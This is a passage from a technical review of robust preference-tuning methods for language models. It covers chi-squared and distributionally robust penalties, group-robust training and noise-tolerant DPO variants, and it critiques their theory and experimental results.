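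They suspect that right-or-wrong questions are an easy case for best-of-N. If the comparison policy spreads its probability over all correct answers in proportion to the reference policy, the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is the same for every correct answer. The average ratio then equals the largest one, and in that case best-of-N with a good N is already nearly optimal. Tasks with finer grades of quality might show a larger difference between the two methods, but the main experiments did not include any.

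### When behavior unfolds over many steps

A chatbot that answers one question effectively makes a single decision, while an agent makes many, each of which affects the situations it meets later. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extends chi-squared regularization to agents by comparing how often two policies reach each situation and take each action in it.

They start from a definition of a reasonable proxy, which is a reward that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. Let $G$ be the improvement in true reward over the base policy and $\hat G$ the improvement in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that

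$$G\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\hat G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,(C-1)}\right),$$

where $C$ is the coverage coefficient computed over situations and actions. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy improvement of 2 standard deviations and $C=5$, the true reward must improve by at least 1 standard deviation. If the policy had to reach $C=17$ for the same proxy improvement, the bound would be −0.5 and would no longer rule out harm.

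A simulation of insulin dosing shows why it matters which situations a policy reaches. The proxy reward counted the cost of insulin, and a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range over time. This drift barely changes a penalty on the difference in actions, but it raises a penalty on the difference in glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the second kind of penalty by training a classifier to distinguish the situations the two policies reach.

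Experiments in five environments compared KL and chi-squared penalties. In the insulin simulation, the true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the base policy. The best penalties on actions alone gave −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared, while penalties on situations and actions together gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. Including situations in the penalty therefore helped far more than switching from KL to chi-squared. Chi-squared usually did as well as KL or better, but KL gave the best result in a pandemic simulation.

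One environment was RLHF for a chatbot, where the two ways of measuring distance coincide. The median gold reward over five seeds was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The spread across seeds was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL. Both penalties prevented the large drop in reward that occurred without one, but the 0.13 difference between chi-squared and KL was smaller than KL's spread across seeds.

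### What the guarantees leave out

χPO's theorem compares policies on the training prompts and by the training raters' preferences. In the identity from earlier, it limits reward error and leaves prompt shift and preference shift alone. Its penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and that distance need not be larger on an unfamiliar prompt. In the earlier chest-pain example, if the reference policy already gives a reassuring answer 30% of the time, always giving one has a coverage coefficient of only 3.3. The penalty is then small even though no rater has ever compared answers to such a question.

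It is also unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from data, as Huang and colleagues note. The best value depends on the coverage coefficient of the policy one hopes to match, and thus on which policies are good. One can set $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ without knowing the coefficient, but the bound then grows with $C(\pi^*)$ instead of its square root. For a policy with a coefficient of 25, that makes the bound five times as large. In practice, a developer would have to try several values and collect new judgments of the results.

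The guarantee also holds only if some reward function explains people's preferences. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce one. A common goal in that case is the *minimax winner*, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of this policy is not enough to find it. They construct two problems in which a minimax winner never uses a response more than twice as often as the reference policy, yet every algorithm fails on at least one by a fixed amount, however many comparisons it has.

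Because a response no longer has a value of its own, showing that a policy has no strong opponent requires data on its possible opponents, including rare ones. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO that works under a stronger condition. For any policy, the data must also cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as the best opponent does.

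## Robustness to a changed mix of prompts

Distributionally robust methods are designed to prepare a model for a different mix of prompts by training it on whichever nearby mix it currently handles worst. Ensembles and chi-squared penalties don't prepare a model for such a change.

### Moving weight to the hardest examples

Suppose a batch contains four examples with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 25%, so the loss is 0.65. Now let an imagined adversary choose the weights, as long as they stay within a total variation distance of 0.25 from equal weights. This lets the adversary move a quarter of the total weight. The most damaging choice is to take it all from the easiest example and give it to the hardest:

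$$0\times0.2+0.25\times0.4+0.25\times0.6+0.5\times1.4=0.95.$$

The robust method takes a training step that lowers this weighted loss, then repeats the process with a new batch.

A chi-squared radius of about 0.22 would also raise the loss to 0.95, with weights of 9%, 16%, 23% and 52%. Chi-squared adjusts each example's weight in proportion to how far that example's loss is from average, while total variation doesn't change the weights of the two middle examples. With either measure, if the training set has no medical prompts, they get no weight at any radius.

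### Two worst cases in one pipeline

Mandal and colleagues apply this reweighting both when they fit the reward and when they tune the policy. To fit the reward, they draw a batch of $n$ comparisons and solve

$$\max_{q:\;\mathrm{TV}(q,\,1/n)\le\rho}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^+)-\hat r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

for the weights $q_i$, where $\rho$ is the radius. They then adjust the reward model to lower the weighted loss. A robust version of DPO does the same with the DPO loss. In both cases the weights apply to whole records, so they can change the balance of votes as well as the mix of prompts.

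To tune the policy, they have it write a response to each prompt in the batch. The fitted reward model scores the responses, and the prompts with the lowest scores, after subtracting the KL term, get extra weight. In theory the next step is a weighted natural policy gradient. In practice they use PPO, which estimates how much better or worse each response did than expected, and multiply that estimate by the prompt's weight.

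This stage takes the fitted reward as given. When the reward model overrates the policy's answers to a prompt, that prompt looks easy and the method gives it less weight, even though the reward is most misleading there.

Low scores are also a poor guide to where the policy could improve. Suppose a policy earns 1.0 on coding prompts, where the best possible is 1.1, and 3.0 on cover letters, where the best possible is 6.0. The adversary moves weight to the coding prompts, although there is almost nothing to gain there. Comparisons also determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so adding 5 to every coding reward would fit the comparisons equally well but make the adversary move weight to cover letters instead. A method based on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward on each prompt, would avoid both problems.

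For total variation, the average worst-case loss within a batch does not in general approach the worst-case loss over the whole distribution as batches grow, although Mandal and colleagues argue that it does. Their proof uses an inequality between two norms in the wrong direction. Suppose one comparison in a million has the maximum loss and the rest have none. Over the whole distribution, a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary give that comparison 20% of the weight, but about 99% of batches of 10,000 don't contain it. The two worst cases then differ by almost 20% of the maximum loss, while their bound allows only 15%. The batch version is milder, which is probably an advantage in practice.

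### Small gains and a sharp drop

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters, on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where the model has to pick the better of two responses. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard errors over five runs.

| Radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
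|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

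The rise in the average from 72.3 to 72.9 is within the noise. The 4.6-point gain on reasoning is about two standard errors, and the 2.5-point loss on hard chat is more than three, so the method seems to trade performance on one kind of prompt for performance on another. In a run reported in more detail, most of the reasoning gain came from a single mathematics test, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern at radius 0.2. It gained 3.1 points on reasoning and lost 5.3 on hard chat, and its average fell from 79.3 to 78.8.

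Radius 0.4 is clearly too large. With 16 comparisons in a batch, the hardest one gets 46% of the weight, compared with 26% at radius 0.2 and 6% in ordinary training. Results also vary widely between runs. One run averaged 74.6, better than ordinary training, even though the mean over five runs was 61.0. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) lists excessive caution and extra computation as common limitations of robust methods.

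On pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations outside the training data, robust DPO at radius 0.4 raised accuracy over ordinary DPO from 61.1% to 64.4% for Gemma and from 67.7% to 72.1% for Mistral. But accuracy also rose on held-out pairs from the training collection, by 1.3 points for Gemma and 2.0 for Mistral, whereas protection against a changed mix should lower accuracy somewhat when the mix stays the same. Part of the gain may therefore have a simpler cause. For example, one pass over the data may have been too little for ordinary DPO, and extra weight on hard pairs may have sped up learning.

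These tests measure whether a model ranks fixed responses correctly. They don't measure how good a tuned policy's own responses are, or whether a gold reward would rise and then fall as optimization continues. Mandal and colleagues cite overoptimization as part of their motivation, but they used a gold reward model only to choose settings for PPO. Some later work treats overoptimization and distribution shift as the same problem. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) refers to "distribution shift, also known as *overoptimization*". But overoptimization comes from a shift in responses, and optimizing for the worst case over prompts doesn't address that.

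### The worst case over groups

An adversary who can reweight individual examples may choose a mix that no real population of users would produce. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) restricts the adversary to groups that the developer defines in advance. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of these groups, so the worst case is the group with the highest average loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. When it draws an example from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights. Groups with high losses gradually get more influence.

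They tested this on classifiers that rely on misleading cues. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird against a land background. Another was to identify hair color, where blond men were rare. The third, MultiNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table compares the methods after tuning each one.

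| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, rare groups upweighted | Worst group, group-robust | Average, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
| Hair color | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 81.4% |

These gains are much larger than those on RewardBench, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Weighting groups in proportion to their rarity did nearly as well on images but failed on MultiNLI, probably because small groups aren't always hard.

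The gains depend on strong regularization or early stopping. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the hair-color classifiers until they fit every training example, the worst group's test accuracy was 41.1% with either method. Weighting the training losses differently has little effect when they are all near zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that for very large models, a broad class of reweighting methods ends up close to ordinary training, even with slight regularization. Preference tuning often stops after one or two passes over the data, so it may leave enough training loss for the weights to matter.

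Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to preference data in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* by minimizing the largest DPO loss of any group. A group can be a topic or a population of raters, and it is identified in the prompt. They call the method GRPO, an abbreviation more often used for an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimization.

In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method lowered the worst group's loss. When the groups differed only in size, weighting them by size gave most of the same improvement. In some other simulations, a robust version of IPO overfit and chose worse responses than ordinary IPO did. Ramesh and colleagues also tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Robust IPO improved the worst country's loss and accuracy, mostly by giving more weight to two countries on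 which the model had done badly before preference tuning. The researchers report that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard.

The survey experiment tests a change in the mix of prompts rather than preference shift. People in different countries prefer different answers, but every prompt names the country, so the model can learn a separate answer for each. A change in who is asking then only changes how often each country appears in the prompts. The model couldn't separate the answers this way for users who don't say where they are from.

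### When one policy is best for every mix

Suppose the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt. As shown earlier, the KL-regularized objective for a prompt is then $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. For any mix of prompts $\mathcal D'$,

$$J(\pi,\mathcal D')=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D'}\Big[\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]\;\le\;J(\pi^*,\mathcal D').$$

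Because $\pi^*$ is at least as good as any other policy on every mix, it has the best worst case, whatever the radius. Ramesh and colleagues prove this for groups, and the same argument applies to the policy-tuning stage of Mandal and colleagues' method.

In the cover-letter example with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy flatters half the time whether cover letters make up 1% of prompts or all of them, so robust tuning would change nothing. The model would still lose value on the site for job seekers, partly because even the best cover-letter reply is worth less than a good coding answer, which no training method can change. The argument holds for any fixed reward, so if the learned reward is wrong, robust tuning produces the same wrong policy as ordinary tuning.

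Robustness to the mix can therefore help only if doing better on some prompts means doing worse on others, for example because they share parameters. Suppose 80% of prompts call for a short answer (length 0) and 20% for a long one (length 1), the loss is the squared distance from the ideal length, and the model must use one length for all prompts. Ordinary training gives a length of 0.2, with a loss of 0.04 on the first kind of prompt and 0.64 on the second. With a total variation radius of 0.3, the adversary can make the two kinds equally common, and the robust solution is a length of 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on both. If the model could vary the length by prompt, it could reach zero loss on every mix, and robustness would not improve it.

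Regularization can also create competition between kinds of prompts. If a developer limits the average KL, a large change on one kind of prompt leaves less room for changes on others. A fixed KL coefficient doesn't create this competition because it penalizes each prompt separately. Early stopping and penalties on large weights also limit what the model can learn across all prompts, which fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group-robust training needs such regularization.

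Training effort spent on some prompts is also unavailable for others. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers, so the reward is reliable. They grouped problems by how often the current model solved them and gave more weight to groups with high losses. The share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 9–13% relative to ordinary training. A second method kept the average number of attempts per problem fixed but gave more attempts to hard problems, and gained 9–11%. Since the second method only redistributes attempts, much of the benefit probably comes from spending less effort on problems the model can already solve.

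A similar limit applies to fitting the reward. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) studies cases where the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not. If the model can represent that relation exactly, ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data is as good as any method, up to a constant factor, for a large class of problems. Reweighting is useful when the model is too simple to fit the relation everywhere, because the weights affect where its errors fall. Real reward models are surely imperfect, but the result suggests that reweighting will help larger models less.

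A developer can test for competition by tuning one model only on the prompts of interest and another on the full mix. If the specialized model does no better on those prompts, reweighting the mix is unlikely to help.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

Mislabeled examples usually have high losses, so a method that optimizes for the worst case will focus on them. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured the damage in *DORO* by training classifiers on 5,049 records to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Two robust methods were less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 records that ordinary training fit worst, the robust methods became stable and accurate. The researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which made ordinary training only slightly worse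 but the robust methods much worse.

Preference data are especially vulnerable to this problem because many votes go against the majority even when nobody made a mistake. In the cover-letter example, 90% of votes favor flattery. If those comparisons were the whole dataset, a radius of 0.2 would let the adversary reduce that share to 70%, which would shrink the fitted reward gap from 2.2 to 0.85. At a radius of 0.4, the adversary could split the votes evenly, which would reduce the gap to zero.

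This may explain the drop on RewardBench. The ordinary Gemma reward model matched about 76% of held-out votes from its training collection. If it matches a similar share of the training votes, any radius above roughly 0.26 lets the adversary put most of the weight on votes the model gets wrong. Giving every response the same score can then produce a lower worst-case loss than ranking most pairs correctly. Very small reward gaps can still rank responses correctly, which might be why some runs at large radii did well. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids mixing up the two kinds of change by keeping prompts and responses fixed and varying only the preferences.

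*DORO* addresses this by discarding a fixed fraction of the highest losses in each batch before looking for the worst case. In the batch of four, discarding the example with a loss of 1.4 leaves an average of 0.4, and a total variation radius of 0.25 raises it to only 0.5. Discarding the highest losses improved accuracy and stability in the paper's experiments. But the discarded example might have been a correctly labeled prompt of a rare kind, which the robust method was supposed to protect. The loss alone doesn't show whether an example is mislabeled or rare, so a developer would have to relabel some of the discarded examples to find out. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) handles both outliers and changes in the distribution in a single formulation, which reduces to ordinary robust optimization when the data are clean and to outlier-resistant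 learning when the distribution doesn't change.

Group weights are less sensitive to individual mistakes because they depend on a group's average loss. But groups can differ in how much their raters disagree. A perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.33 on a group where 90% of votes go to the better response, and 0.58 on a group where only 73% do. Group-robust training will keep adding weight to the second group even though there is nothing left to learn from it. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would correct this, but the developer would first have to estimate that loss, for example by having several raters judge the same pairs.

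## Robustness to changed or noisy preferences

Votes can mislead a developer even when the mix of prompts stays the same. Raters sometimes record the wrong choice by accident. Their preferences may also differ from those of the model's users, or the users' preferences may change after the developer has collected the votes. Papers on robust preference optimization often treat these problems as one, although they need different remedies.

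### What more votes can fix

In the cover-letter example, raters who see both replies prefer flattery 90% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2.2. Suppose they click the wrong button in one of every five comparisons. The recorded share for flattery is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.05. More votes from the same raters would make the 74% more precise and confirm that flattery is more popular, but the gap would stay too small until the developer estimated the error rate and corrected for it.

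Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but a fifth of the raters have the opposite taste and choose the candid reply 90% of the time. The recorded share is 74% again. With one anonymous vote per rater, no amount of data can distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. Asking the same raters again can, because tastes usually persist, unlike mistakes.

More votes from the raters don't help if the users are a different population. They also don't help with *preference drift*, a change in what users want over time, unless the new votes come from current users. Even then, old votes slow the correction. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 old votes, 90% of them for flattery, and 1,000 new votes that split evenly. The pooled share for flattery is 86% and the fitted gap is 1.85, although the current gap is zero. The developer would have to discard the old votes or give them less weight.

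*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about preferences. It lists mistakes by AI judges, human subjectivity, inconsistency, and changes in one annotator's judgment over time as sources of this uncertainty. The argument seems right for a judge's systematic bias but too pessimistic about random inconsistency, which averages out with more data.

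### Correcting a known error rate

The most direct remedy for accidental errors has no adversary. rDPO, a method by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), assumes that the developer knows the rate $\varepsilon$ at which labels flip. Let $m$ be the DPO margin, the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser, and let $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ be the usual loss. rDPO replaces this loss with

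$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This equals the loss on the correct votes when averaged over the random flips. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.2$ turns the recorded 74% back into 90% and restores the gap of 2.2. But overestimating the error rate can leave the loss with no minimum, so the margin grows without limit. This happens with $\varepsilon=0.3$, where the implied true share is $(0.74-0.3)/0.4$, or 110%.

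Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier variant, instead uses a weighted average of the two losses, $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$. This shrinks the gap in the example further, from 1.05 to 0.59, whereas rDPO undoes the shrinkage that errors cause.

### Reweighting pairs in opposite directions

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a method that doesn't need the error rate. Their Dr. DPO minimizes

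$$-\beta'\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big],$$

which weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$. They describe this as optimizing against the worst case, but the weights favor pairs that the model already fits, so it is really a best case. In their own illustration, one correct pair has a loss of 0.1 and one flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta'=0.1$, almost all the weight goes to the correct pair. This is sensible if high losses usually come from wrong labels.

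KLDPO, one of the two methods by Xu and colleagues, does the reverse. Its adversary can choose any reweighting of the records within a KL radius. The worst reweighting weights each record in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger radius. In practice, the algorithm computes these weights within each batch, after gathering the losses from all processors, because weights based on a handful of pairs would be very noisy. With $\tau=0.1$, almost all the weight in the two-pair illustration would go to the flipped pair.

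The two losses have simple solutions when each pair has many votes and the model can set every margin freely. KLDPO, in its exact form $\tau\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell/\tau}]$, divides the ordinary DPO margin by $1+1/\tau$. When $\beta'$ exceeds 1, Dr. DPO divides it by $1-1/\beta'$, which enlarges it. At the recommended default of $\beta'=1$, the Dr. DPO loss has no finite minimum. It keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the majority's choice, however narrow the majority, so only early stopping and the model's limited flexibility keep the margins finite.

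Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO with Pythia-2.8B on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) data. They randomly flipped some training labels and measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 also compared the tuned model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. Dr. DPO's responses won 56.7% of the time when no labels were flipped and 61.7% when 40% were flipped. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so these win rates are probably uncertain by several points.

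Other groups found that Dr. DPO had a smaller advantage over DPO, or none. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, tuned Mistral-7B on HH without adding label flips. Dr. DPO won 75.2% of comparisons, DPO 74.8% and rDPO 77.8%, with an uncertainty of about 2 points each. In the *TPO* experiments described below, Dr. DPO had a lower average accuracy than DPO in all ten comparisons. Those experiments changed what people wanted instead of flipping labels at random, and discounting surprising votes, as Dr. DPO does, works poorly when those votes are informative.

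### Moving the records

WDPO, the other method by Xu and colleagues, optimizes for the worst case within a Wasserstein ball, so its adversary can alter records as well as reweight them. For a small radius $\rho$, the worst case is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how sensitive that loss is to the record $z$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\rho\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2}.$$

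The algorithm can't differentiate with respect to words, so it uses their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. In distributed training it also drops the square root and penalizes each pair's squared gradient separately. Xu and colleagues justify this as an upper bound, but the bound holds only when the average squared gradient is at least 1.

The approximation also narrows what the method protects against. The full Wasserstein ball includes records with flipped votes, but a vote has no embedding, so the algorithm's penalty covers only small changes to the wording. This penalty makes the policy less sensitive to phrasing, which may help on many kinds of new data, but it doesn't model people with different preferences.

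Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the parameters found by either method and their ideal values shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. At the slower rate, halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Sahu and Wells later proved the faster rate for both methods in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. In these theorems, the ideal values are those that minimize the robust loss with unlimited data, and they may not suit a new population.

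In the smallest of their three sets of experiments, Xu and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on preferences that gave a weight of 0.9 to fear in the text and 0.1 to anger, then scored its responses with increasing weight on anger. DPO did best near the training weights and deteriorated sharply away from them, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. They may have stayed stable because they moved the model less toward fear, so it had less to lose as the weight on fear fell. Training lasted 40 epochs, so a comparison with DPO using a stronger KL penalty or fewer epochs would have been informative.

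The next experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 qualities separately. The researchers trained the model on preferences for two qualities at a time, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested it on five measures, including some not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. Because they also improved on the qualities used in training, some of the gains probably reflect better training in general.

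The largest experiment used ArmoRM's overall score for training and tested general abilities. The table gives percentage scores for instruction following (IFEval), hard mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MuSR).

| Model | Test | DPO | WDPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 55 | 62 | 74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 8 | 6 | 19 |
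| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 62 | not run | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 3 | not run | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MuSR | 44 | not run | 36 |

Some of these gains are very large, but the DPO scores look low. In the TPO experiments, which trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with a different recipe, ordinary DPO scored 75.4 on IFEval and 19.5 on MATH, about the same as KLDPO here. KLDPO may therefore have avoided damage that this DPO run caused. These benchmarks also don't measure whether a different group of people would like the responses.

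### Changing only the vote shares

An adversary with power over whole records can put weight on prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* takes that power away. Its method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only $q$, the estimated probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The new probability $p$ must satisfy

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

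This is a chi-squared ball without the factor of one half. The adversary always moves $q$ as far as it can against the model's current preference, so the worst case has a closed form. If $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the loss is

$$q\,\ell(m)+(1-q)\,\ell(-m)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|,$$

unless the adversary reaches a probability of 0 or 1 first. The last term penalizes confidence, and does so most where people are evenly divided. No approximation is necessary, and the extra computation is negligible.

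DPO-PRO needs an estimate of $q$, which can come from several votes on the same pair, repeated queries to an AI judge, or the scores of an existing reward model. With a single vote per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the penalty is zero, and the method is ordinary DPO. A developer can keep the penalty by treating each vote as, say, 95% certain, but then every pair has the same assumed uncertainty.

In the main experiment, the researchers tuned Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback, a general collection of 60,000 comparisons. A reward model supplied the true preferences, which the researchers mixed with their opposites. The table shows how often the tuned model's response scored higher than the dataset's preferred response.

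| Weight on the opposite preference | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 23.2% | 24.1% |

The paper concludes that DPO-PRO does best on this measure at every noise level, but both DPO and Dr. DPO outperformed it at 30% noise. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Dr. DPO did best at 0% and 30%, and DPO-PRO did best only at 60%.

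The 60% setting is an odd test of noise because most of the labels are wrong. A true preference of any strength produces a recorded share between 40% and 60%. With $\rho=0.1$, the adversary can push every such share past 50%, so the best margin is zero for every pair and the loss is lowest at the untuned model. DPO-PRO therefore seems to have done well because it learned almost nothing, and its 24.1% is probably close to the untuned model's score.

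A second experiment tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write reward functions for a maternal health program that decides which women receive phone calls. An AI judge supplied about 9,500 comparisons, with ten queries per pair to estimate $q$. At 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO 55.0%. There is no obvious reason for noise to nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so the differences may be largely due to chance.

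### Separate limits for groups, prompts and votes

*TPO* lets its adversary change the data in three ways, each with its own radius. The adversary can change the proportions of predefined groups, as in group-robust training. Within each group, it can shift the prompt embeddings. It can also flip each vote with probability up to $\rho$. These choices don't constrain one another, so the worst case can be found in steps.

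The limit on votes gives another closed form, $\ell(m)+\rho\max(m,0)$. The second term penalizes only pairs that the model ranks correctly, because the adversary gains nothing by flipping the others. For a single vote, ordinary DPO keeps raising the margin indefinitely, while this loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho<0.5$, which is about 2.9 for $\rho=0.05$. When $\rho\geq 0.5$, the loss is lowest at $m=0$.

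Each training step first searches for the small change in each prompt's embedding that maximizes this loss minus a penalty on the size of the change. It then raises the weights of groups with high losses and updates the policy. Finding the exact worst case would also require optimizing the strength of the penalty, but the algorithm keeps it fixed to save computation.

The researchers used the emotion data again, with groups that a clustering algorithm found in the text. They tested changed group proportions, synonyms in the prompts, changed weights on two rewards, and all three together. The table gives Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy in percent.

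| Method | Changed preferences, average | Changed preferences, worst group | All three changes, average | All three changes, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.0 | 81.5 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, votes only | 83.3 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, all three | 85.4 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

The full method had the highest average accuracy in every setting on both Qwen and Llama-3.2-1B. But when preferences changed, protecting against changed prompts helped more than protecting against changed votes. This may simply be because smoothing the model's response to small changes in wording is good regularization. WDPO also does this, and it beat DPO under these shifts on Qwen but had a lower average accuracy than DPO in all five settings on Llama.

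With deliberately flipped labels, the results matched the methods' assumptions better. rDPO did best when the flips were random. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did well at high ones. On general benchmarks, TPO mostly matched DPO but did better on instruction following. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, rose 4.2 points, from 75.4 to 79.6, and 2.2 of those points came without any allowance for flipped votes.

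### Learned rewards and synthetic responses

Sahu and Wells apply the worst case to REBEL, an algorithm that turns policy optimization into a regression. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward function $r$ scores them. The next policy minimizes the average of

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

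so the change in the log-odds of the two responses should equal $\eta$ times their reward gap. The robust version, DRO-REBEL, adds a gradient penalty for a Wasserstein ball or reweights the pairs for a KL ball. For a chi-squared ball, each update also solves for one extra number. Sahu and Wells report that it beat both ordinary and earlier robust methods on the emotion and ArmoRM tests and on HH.

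Their bounds avoid the exponential factor that the Bradley–Terry model introduces into DPO's guarantees. When $r$ is learned from votes, though, the same difficulty arises in fitting the reward model. As with a changed mix of prompts, reweighting makes no difference if the policy can match every reward gap exactly.

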